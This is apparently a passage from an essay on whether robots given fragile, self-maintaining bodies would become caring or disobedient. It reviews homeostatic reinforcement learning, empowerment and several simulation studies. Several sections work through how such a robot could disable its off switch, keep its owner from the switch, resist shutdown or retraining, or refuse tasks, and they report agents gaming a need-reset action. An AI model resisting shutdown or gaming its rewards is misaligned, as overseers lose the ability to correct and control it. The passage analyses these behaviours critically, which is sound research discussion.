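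None of this covers household robots. Part 1 of the standard (ISO, 2025) excludes consumer products, medical and military robots, and service robots in places open to the public. Part 2 assumes a workplace where the public has little or no access and the people near the robot are working adults. A kitchen may have toddlers in it, and a robot there has to touch almost everything it works with. A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots, but Feng and colleagues class it with the standards on unsafe contact. They say the least developed rules are those for robots that work perfectly but make bad decisions. The EU's AI Act counts most advanced physical AI as high-risk and requires human oversight of it, but Alt and colleagues say there are no good technical solutions yet for meeting that requirement.

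## Whether a body that must maintain itself would make a machine caring or disobedient

Christov-Moore and colleagues want to change a robot's motives, which speed limits and stop buttons leave as they are. They would change them in the opposite direction from LeCun and Hawkins. They think people could trust a robot more if it could suffer lasting damage and die, because it would have to look after itself and might learn from that to look after others. They have in mind robots working for long periods in unpredictable places, such as care homes, disaster zones and space.

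In this section, embodiment means having a body that maintains itself. Supporters of the proposal use "drive" to mean both a stake in one's own existence and a reward term that a programmer writes for some need, such as energy. Their experiments involve only reward terms.

The idea goes back to 2019, when Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio published *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*. According to Wyrick's summary in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025), they argued that a machine that must keep its body within a viable range becomes vulnerable much as living things are, and that its efforts to stay in balance could make it adaptable and perhaps empathetic. *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), by Christov-Moore, Man, Damasio and others, set out a pathway to artificial empathy. Damasio also co-wrote the 2025 paper, and Man helped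 run the main experiments it cites.

### From a fragile body to care for others

Five claims connect a fragile body to care for other people:

1. A robot with a body is part of its environment, so events can change its sensors, its motors and even its policy.
2. Some of these changes are irreversible, and the worst leave the robot unable to act at all.
3. To keep going, the robot needs a homeostatic drive, which pushes it to stay in the range where it still works.
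4. Over a long and unpredictable future, the best way to satisfy that drive is to keep many options open and under control. Christov-Moore and colleagues call this maximising empowerment.
5. Other agents affect how many options the robot has, so it comes to value their ability to act.

Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest creating the conditions in claims 1 and 2 with simulations in which a camera loses detail as energy falls, wear weakens the motors, or damage erases memories. They measure how irreversible a change is by the time and energy needed to undo it. For example, putting the lid back on a glass jar takes a second, while mending a smashed jar takes far longer. Death is irreversible by this measure because a dead agent can't undo anything.

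They hope that an agent that has learned this from experience will be wary of drastic actions in general, including gambles with a high reward. That habit would be valuable in a powerful machine, but the agent mainly learns from experience how to avoid losing its own options. If the household robot breaks the mug that its owner's grandmother made, for example, it loses almost nothing it could have used.

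Claim 3 holds for anything that is going to last, but a breakable machine won't necessarily have such a drive. A wine glass is breakable and has no drives. Organisms have the drive because those without it tended to leave no descendants. For a robot to have it, someone has to write it in as a reward or find training that produces it.

### Hunger as a number

Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a way to write it in 2011. In their homeostatic reinforcement learning, the drive D is the distance between the agent's internal state and its set points. With several needs, a programmer can square each gap and add the results:

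D = (h₁ − h₁*)² + (h₂ − h₂*)² + ...

Each h is the present level of one need and h* is its set point. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = β × (D before − D after)

The constant β only sets the scale of the reward. In one simulation that Yoshida and Man describe in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), the set point for energy is 0, a piece of food adds 0.1, and β is 100. An agent at −0.5 that eats one piece moves to −0.4, so D falls from 0.25 to 0.16 and the reward is 9. If the agent is at −0.1, the same piece gives a reward of only 1. If it is already at 0, eating takes it past the set point and the reward is −1.

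This behaves like appetite, so it appeals to people who worry about machines that never stop seeking more. It is still a reward term of the kind Byrnes describes, with set points that a programmer chose.

### Four options and an off switch

Empowerment is also a number. It is the most information, in bits, that an agent's choice of action could carry about the state that follows:

empowerment = max I(A; S′)

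Here A is the action, S′ is the later state, I is the mutual information between them, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. Intuitively, this is how much someone who saw only the outcome could work out about what the agent had done.

Suppose the household robot has four commands, and each reliably takes it to a different room. Its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two commands lead to the same room, only three outcomes are possible, and its empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If a fault sends the robot to a random room whatever the command, its empowerment is 0, even though it could end up in any of the four rooms, because the command doesn't affect where it goes. A dead or switched-off robot stays in one state whatever the command, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0.

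A robot that maximised only empowerment would therefore avoid its off switch. Over three moves, with four different results from each, it could reach 64 outcomes, which is 6 bits. If there is a 5% chance that its owner switches it off first, its empowerment drops to 0.95 × 6 = 5.7 bits. Disabling the switch would restore the missing 0.3 bits, so the robot would do it whenever that reduced its other options by less than 0.3 bits. This incentive would persist, whereas the coffee robot's ends once it has delivered the coffee.

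Christov-Moore and colleagues want empowerment to serve homeostasis, not to be maximised for its own sake, and claim 4 is supposed to connect the two. But the two drives can lead to different behaviour. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (2022), Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues put an empowerment-seeking agent in a simulated building with food in the corners. It went back and forth between the food and the middle of a room, from which it could reach the most places. A robot that only needed to stay charged and keep its motors cool would have no reason to visit the middle of the room, and could sit beside its charger.

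Christov-Moore and colleagues could reply that chargers fail, and that a robot with many options will survive surprises that would destroy one with few. This is a good reply for a robot on Mars, but in a house with reliable electricity, a homeostatic robot has much less reason to seek options, and so less reason to take the last step towards valuing other people's options.

### Why other people would matter to it

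One of the last step's two parts is the claim that cooperation gives everyone more options than isolation or conflict. Suppose the robot can bring about four outcomes alone (2 bits), but sixteen (4 bits) if its owner opens doors and repairs its arm. It then has a reason to keep the owner healthy and able to help. Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that agents may gain options in the short term by restricting others, but think this usually backfires when agents depend on one another.

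This reasoning leaves out the robot's incentive to remove the owner's ability to stop it. If the helpful owner also has a 5% chance of switching the robot off, the robot has 3.8 bits. That is far more than the 2 bits it would have without the owner, so it has a reason to protect the owner's ability to help it. But it would have the full 4 bits if the owner could still repair its arm but couldn't reach the switch.

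Such a robot would also have little reason to look after someone who couldn't help it in return, such as a patient too ill to leave bed. Yet eldercare is one of the uses that Christov-Moore and colleagues mention.

The other part of the step might apply to this patient. They argue that the boundary between self and surroundings isn't fixed in a body that is part of the world. An agent may come to treat anything it can reliably predict and coordinate with, including other agents, as part of itself. They suggest this is why social animals quickly identify with others who imitate them or move in time with them.

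Reliability is a strange basis for care. If a robot counted things as part of its self according to how predictable they are, its charger would qualify more easily than a confused patient who wakes at three in the morning and refuses medicine. The charger is in the same place every day and always does the same thing.

### Feeding a hungry partner

Experiments can test whether agents that look after themselves begin to look after each other. Yoshida and Man based their simplest simulation on capuchin monkeys, which share food through a mesh when only one of them can reach it. One agent, the Possessor, has all the food. At every step it either eats or passes food to the Partner, which can do nothing for itself. A well-fed agent has a 10% chance of becoming hungry at each step, and the simulation restarts if either agent stays hungry for ten steps in a row.

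Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of Possessor. One had only its own hunger to deal with. Another could also see whether the Partner was hungry. A third couldn't see this, but the Partner's hunger counted towards its own drive:

D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner)

The fourth kind had both the information and the shared drive. Over 20 training runs for each kind, only the Possessors with the shared drive learned to keep the Partner fed, and seeing its hunger without sharing it made no difference. Among those with the drive, the ones that couldn't see the hunger passed food all the time, while the ones that could were more likely to pass it when the Partner needed it.

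In a harder version, the food was at one end of a corridor and the Partner at the other, so the Possessor had to carry each meal across. The Possessor also had to estimate the Partner's energy from its "expression", a set of five numbers that varied with the Partner's internal state. Some Possessors learned to read these expressions from how their own expressions matched their own energy. Others had an untrained reader that produced arbitrary estimates. The table gives the average number of steps before either agent left the survivable range.

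| What the Possessor had | With a trained reader | With an untrained reader |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the Partner | 342–356 | 295–368 |
| Shared drive | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625–2,812 | 1,125–1,182 |

The top row is close to what total neglect would produce. Each agent loses 0.003 units of energy per step and fails at −1, so an agent that starts at its set point and never eats lasts about 333 steps.

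These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that care follows from vulnerability. All the Possessors had needs of their own, but only those with the extra term helped. Yoshida and Man wrote that term and chose 0.5 as its weight. At a weight of 0 the Partner starves, and a negative weight would reward the Possessor for keeping the Partner hungry. In an earlier version of the study, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), they concluded that agents will help only if they have some motivation beyond their own homeostasis. Christov-Moore and colleagues report the result accurately and reasonably describe the extra term as extending the boundaries of the homeostatic self, although the programmers made that extension.

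The experiments leave the longer argument partly untested for two reasons. First, the agents weren't mortal in the sense that Christov-Moore and colleagues require, since the simulation restarted after every failure. Second, the agents gave little weight to the distant future. Yoshida and Man discounted future rewards by 1% per step, so a rescue 500 steps away counted for less than 1% of its value. In a third simulation, both agents could move around a field, and each had a 1 in 2,000 chance per step of an accident that left it unable to move until the other brought food. Although each agent might eventually need the other, they again helped only when they shared a drive. An agent that planned much further ahead might have looked after its rescuer, though for its own sake.

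Having a body did help the Possessor read the Partner's feelings, because it could learn by studying itself. This made its help more effective but didn't give it a reason to help, much as grounding helps a robot recognise a clean plate without making it want one. The method worked because both agents turned feelings into expressions in exactly the same way. Robots and people don't, so a robot that studied its own overheating motors would learn little about what a person's frown means.

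Wyrick trained small neural networks on a cooperation game called Frog and Toad, and some developed internal patterns that responded both to their own distress and to the other player's. Wyrick designed the game to promote cooperation and used supervised learning, in which the training data supply the right answers, so this result doesn't show care arising unprompted either. Wyrick also gives a reason not to rely on shared distress alone. People overwhelmed by someone else's pain sometimes act to relieve their own discomfort instead of helping. The Possessor couldn't do this, because it could reduce the shared drive only by feeding the Partner, but a care robot could relieve its own distress by leaving the room.

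### The pet and the fence

Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite an experiment in which nobody wrote in a concern for others. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave their agents no task and no ordinary reward. An agent following their maximum occupancy principle tries to have as varied a future as possible, and at each step it scores:

α × (variety of its own actions) + β × (variety of the states that follow)

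Variety here means entropy, which is the logarithm of the number of possibilities when all are equally likely. The designer chooses the weights α and β. This β is unrelated to the one in the hunger formula.

The agent shares a space with a pet that moves at random. A lever in one corner opens and closes a fence, which confines the pet but not the agent. When β is 0, the agent plays with the lever to vary its own actions, and the fence is open about half the time. When β equals α, the agent leaves the fence open almost all the time, giving up some variety in its own actions but letting the pet move freely. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism.

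The agent opens the fence because it values variety in the world, and a pet wandering at random supplies more variety when it has more space. A pet with nine possible moves adds log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits per step, but only about 2.6 if the fence blocks three of them. The result looks more like emergent care than anything Yoshida and Man found, since the agent has no term for the pet's welfare. But the agent would have the same reason to open the fence for a ball rolling at random, for a pet that wanted to sleep in a corner, or if there were a busy road on the other side.

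Another of their experiments supports this reading. They made one room of a building so noisy that an agent inside it moved at random whatever it tried to do. Raising β, the same weight that led agents to free the pet, made them more inclined to spend time in that room, although far-sighted agents kept away when they couldn't reliably get food.

The pet result also depends on a drive to seek varied futures, which differs from the empowerment drive in claim 4. Empowerment doesn't count variety that the agent can't control, such as a pet's random wandering. Christov-Moore and colleagues treat the two drives as related versions of one idea, and both do favor survival. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) explains that agents seeking varied futures avoid terminal states because no more variety is possible there. Such an agent might open the fence for the pet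 and still keep its owner away from the off switch.

### Goals that can be satisfied

Homeostasis might make machines safer for a reason that has nothing to do with care. An agent that wants as much as possible of something never has enough, whereas an agent with a set point does. Pihlakas (2025) argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* that designers should give AI systems several goals of this kind, and penalise each one for missing its target in either direction:

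score = −w₁(x₁ − target₁)² − w₂(x₂ − target₂)² − ...

Each x measures the current state of one goal, and each w is that goal's importance. Suppose an agent is responsible for 10 units of food and 10 of water. If its score were the total amount, 20 units of food and no water would be as good as 10 of each. With the squared penalties and equal weights of 1, 10 of each scores 0, while 20 units of food and no water scores −200, so extra food can't make up for a lack of water.

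Pihlakas expects that an agent told to make 100 paperclips would make about 100 and then rest. It would have little to gain from extreme measures, because no goal offers unlimited reward. Pihlakas also expects the agent to have little reason to plan far ahead or resist new instructions, because it would expect people to change its targets from time to time. Pihlakas also limits safety goals, since an agent with an unlimited desire to be certain it had done no harm could use up enormous resources checking.

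These advantages are real, but they depend on what the set point is for. An agent can finish making a hundred paperclips, but it has to keep correcting its body temperature or battery level, which drifts as soon as it stops. An agent that plans ahead and wants to keep its energy near a set point therefore has a reason to stay switched on for ever, at least if its score keeps counting after someone turns it off. Pihlakas's argument thus supports homeostatic goals about paperclips and dinner plates much better than it supports the self-maintaining robots of Christov-Moore and colleagues.

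An agent that has met its goal could still cause harm. It could simply set up another program to guard its paperclips, and that program might act without limit. Pihlakas also accepts that some goals, such as accumulating money, have no natural set point, and suggests that each extra unit should then count for less.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could hold to a set point. At each of 100 steps, a model chose how much to add to a quantity that also rose and fell at random, with access to its full history and scores. Each model had ten runs. Both mostly succeeded when there was one quantity to control.

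When there were two independent quantities, both models sometimes kept adding to one long after it had passed its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini raised its additions by 5 units at a time, with only brief interruptions, until it was adding 325. The quantity ended almost 11,000 units above its target of 100. By then the penalty was about 110,000 points a step and the additions earned at most 325, and both figures were available to the model.

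Failures like this usually followed a period of sensible play, so the models seem to have understood the task. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have started to copy the pattern of their own recent moves, or reverted to a tendency to maximise. The models are old, and newer ones may do better. But the result shows that giving a model a goal with a limit doesn't guarantee that it will stay within the limit, because the scoring here set the limit correctly and the models still didn't keep to it.

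Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, found a different failure in agents trained from scratch. The agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They also had three needs, satisfied by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5, so the drive began at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Agents were rewarded for reducing the drive, so one that failed the task could collect at most 0.75 in an episode. Finishing the task was worth more than that in every layout Metoyer checked.

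Metoyer then added an action that reset all the needs to zero. The best possible policy would use it once or twice and still finish the task, but agents learned the task in only 2 of 80 runs with the reset action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second environment the figures were 0 of 20 and 20 of 20. The agents' choices stayed close to random, so they hadn't learned to live on resets either. The easy relief seems to have stopped them from learning anything better. A penalty of 0.1 for each reset solved the problem in every run.

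These were small networks in simple mazes, but the result matters for any robot whose care for a patient depends on a reading of the patient's distress. If the robot can change the reading, even a modest and strictly limited reward may teach it nothing about nursing. A real body, unlike a simulated one, offers some protection when the reading measures the robot's own needs, because a robot that resets its battery gauge still runs out of power. It doesn't protect the patient in the same way, because the patient can go on suffering while the robot's distress reading is zero and its own body works perfectly.

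### The robot that overheats

Di Paolo also links caring to having a body that can fall apart, but the machine he describes is much less compliant than the one Christov-Moore and colleagues hope for.

His view builds on autopoiesis, the self-production that Maturana and Varela saw in living cells. In 2005 he pointed out a tension in this idea, which Quanta Magazine explains. A cell has to take in matter and energy to produce itself, but it also has to keep the world out to remain a distinct thing. Its needs and surroundings keep changing, so no fixed compromise works, and the cell has to sense its own condition and adjust what passes through its membrane. This makes it a simple agent, autonomous in the biologists' sense, for which some things are good and others bad.

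Di Paolo imagines a robot that keeps its skills only by using them. Using them heats it up and drains its energy, but it needs the same skills to cool down and recharge, so it has to work enough to keep them without overheating. Such a robot wouldn't be indifferent to anything it did. If asked to take on a job, it might answer, "Isn't it better if I do it tomorrow?"

This is why Di Paolo rejects Hinton's idea of survival as a derived goal. A system that really cared would put its own existence before its owner's goals. The coffee robot, by contrast, protects itself only so that it can deliver the coffee, and would destroy itself if that was the surest way to do so. Di Paolo used to ask his students whether they really wanted an autonomous robot, because they probably couldn't send it to Mars. It would say the trip was too risky and tell them to go instead.

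Christov-Moore and colleagues want vulnerable robots for jobs that include space missions and disaster response. They could cite firefighters, whose willingness to enter burning buildings shows that caring about one's own survival doesn't rule out taking risks for others. But firefighters take those risks because of their social instincts, their training and colleagues they would be ashamed to let down, while their vulnerability makes the job frightening. A robot would need an equivalent of these influences, and the evidence from Yoshida and Man suggests that someone would have to build it.

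Di Paolo's robot is a thought experiment, and he may overstate how much survival would dominate its behavior. Salmon die after spawning and worker bees die after stinging, so living things don't always put their own existence first. His comparison with current machines is stronger, since a language model risks nothing by what it writes. A truly autonomous one would damage itself by writing the wrong words, have moods and interests of its own, and sometimes stop responding to save energy. Few companies would pay for that, so developers have little commercial reason to build such a machine even if they learn how.

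Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, argues that a generally intelligent agent needs drives such as curiosity and the urge to explore, and that these are rooted in self-preservation. A robot waiter or nursing-home attendant without them would keep making bad choices and asking for instructions. But the same drives would also let an agent deceive and disobey, so Minai considers near-total human control impossible even in principle. He suggests aiming for behaviour that almost everyone finds acceptable almost all the time, which is about what people expect from well-behaved humans and trained animals.

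Much of this follows from Minai's definition of general intelligence as an agent's ability to exploit its environment on its own behalf. An agent that only served other people's ends couldn't qualify, however capable it was. Language-model agents now do long and varied jobs without hunger, fear or a body to maintain, which is strong evidence that useful general ability doesn't require a drive to survive. Minai is more convincing about the trade-off, because an attendant that can handle a night shift alone has to be allowed to make decisions that nobody has checked.

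### Foreseeing a motive and being able to overrule it

A robot that sometimes refused orders might be safer than an obedient one if people could predict when it would refuse. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that machines that grow powerful before they face any risk of death may end up with motives completely foreign to biological life. Machines that had faced that risk from the start would share our predicament, so we would understand what they wanted and why.

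The philosopher Carlsmith accepts part of this in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a response to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that current methods produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives, and that a superintelligence with such drives would be catastrophic. Carlsmith agrees that the less human-like a machine's motives are, the harder it is for people to predict how those motives will apply in a new situation.

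But Carlsmith doesn't think safe motives have to be human-like. In his view, safety depends mostly on an AI following instructions and turning down opportunities to deceive people or seize power, and it could do that reliably for reasons nobody would recognise. He compares this to image classifiers, which make mistakes no person would make but are dependable enough for many uses. He also notes that when current AIs misbehave, they have mostly been pursuing aims that people can understand, such as finishing a task. He still considers it extremely dangerous to depend on strange motives in machines more intelligent than people, and wants any period of doing so to be short.

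A robot that must maintain itself may also have less in common with people than it seems. A robot that avoids a flat battery and a cracked joint is somewhat like a person who fears hunger and a broken leg, but it has no childhood, family or reputation, and these explain much of what people do. Having more in common also does not always make behaviour easier to predict. People can easily predict that a hungry dog will go for an unattended steak, but they find it much harder to predict what a colleague, with whom they share far more, will do when offered a bribe.

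Keeping options open can also make an agent less predictable. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated a mouse that had to lure a cat away from some food by leading it around an obstacle. A mouse rewarded only for staying alive went clockwise 90% of the time. A mouse that sought a varied future went each way about equally often, and it often teased the cat first. An observer could have predicted that both mice would go for the food and avoid the cat, but not which way the second mouse would go. The same unpredictability in a robot arm would matter a great deal to someone standing near it.

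Where human-like motives make a machine predictable, the behavior we predict may be unwelcome. Carlsmith remarks that people generally resist being killed or brainwashed, the nearest human equivalents of shutting an AI down and changing its values. If a robot's motives came from a predicament like ours, one of the easiest predictions would be that it would resist being switched off.

Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that "an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction." They answer that agents powerful enough to reshape the world, but with no stake in it, may be even more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction because they share our priorities. They offer no experiment for either claim. Tests on language models provide limited evidence to the contrary, since models without bodies mostly complied once their instructions gave shutdown priority.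 But those models weren't powerful enough to reshape the world, so the tests don't settle the comparison Christov-Moore and colleagues make.

Their definitions suggest a partial solution that they don't discuss. A state is terminal for an agent only if the agent can't expect to act again. A robot that had woken up from a thousand shutdowns with its memory intact might treat being switched off as people treat sleep, and lose little by allowing it. But the more a robot can count on waking up, the less mortal it is, and mortality was supposed to teach it to care. The approach also works badly for correction, because a robot that its owner switches off to retrain will want different things when it wakes up.
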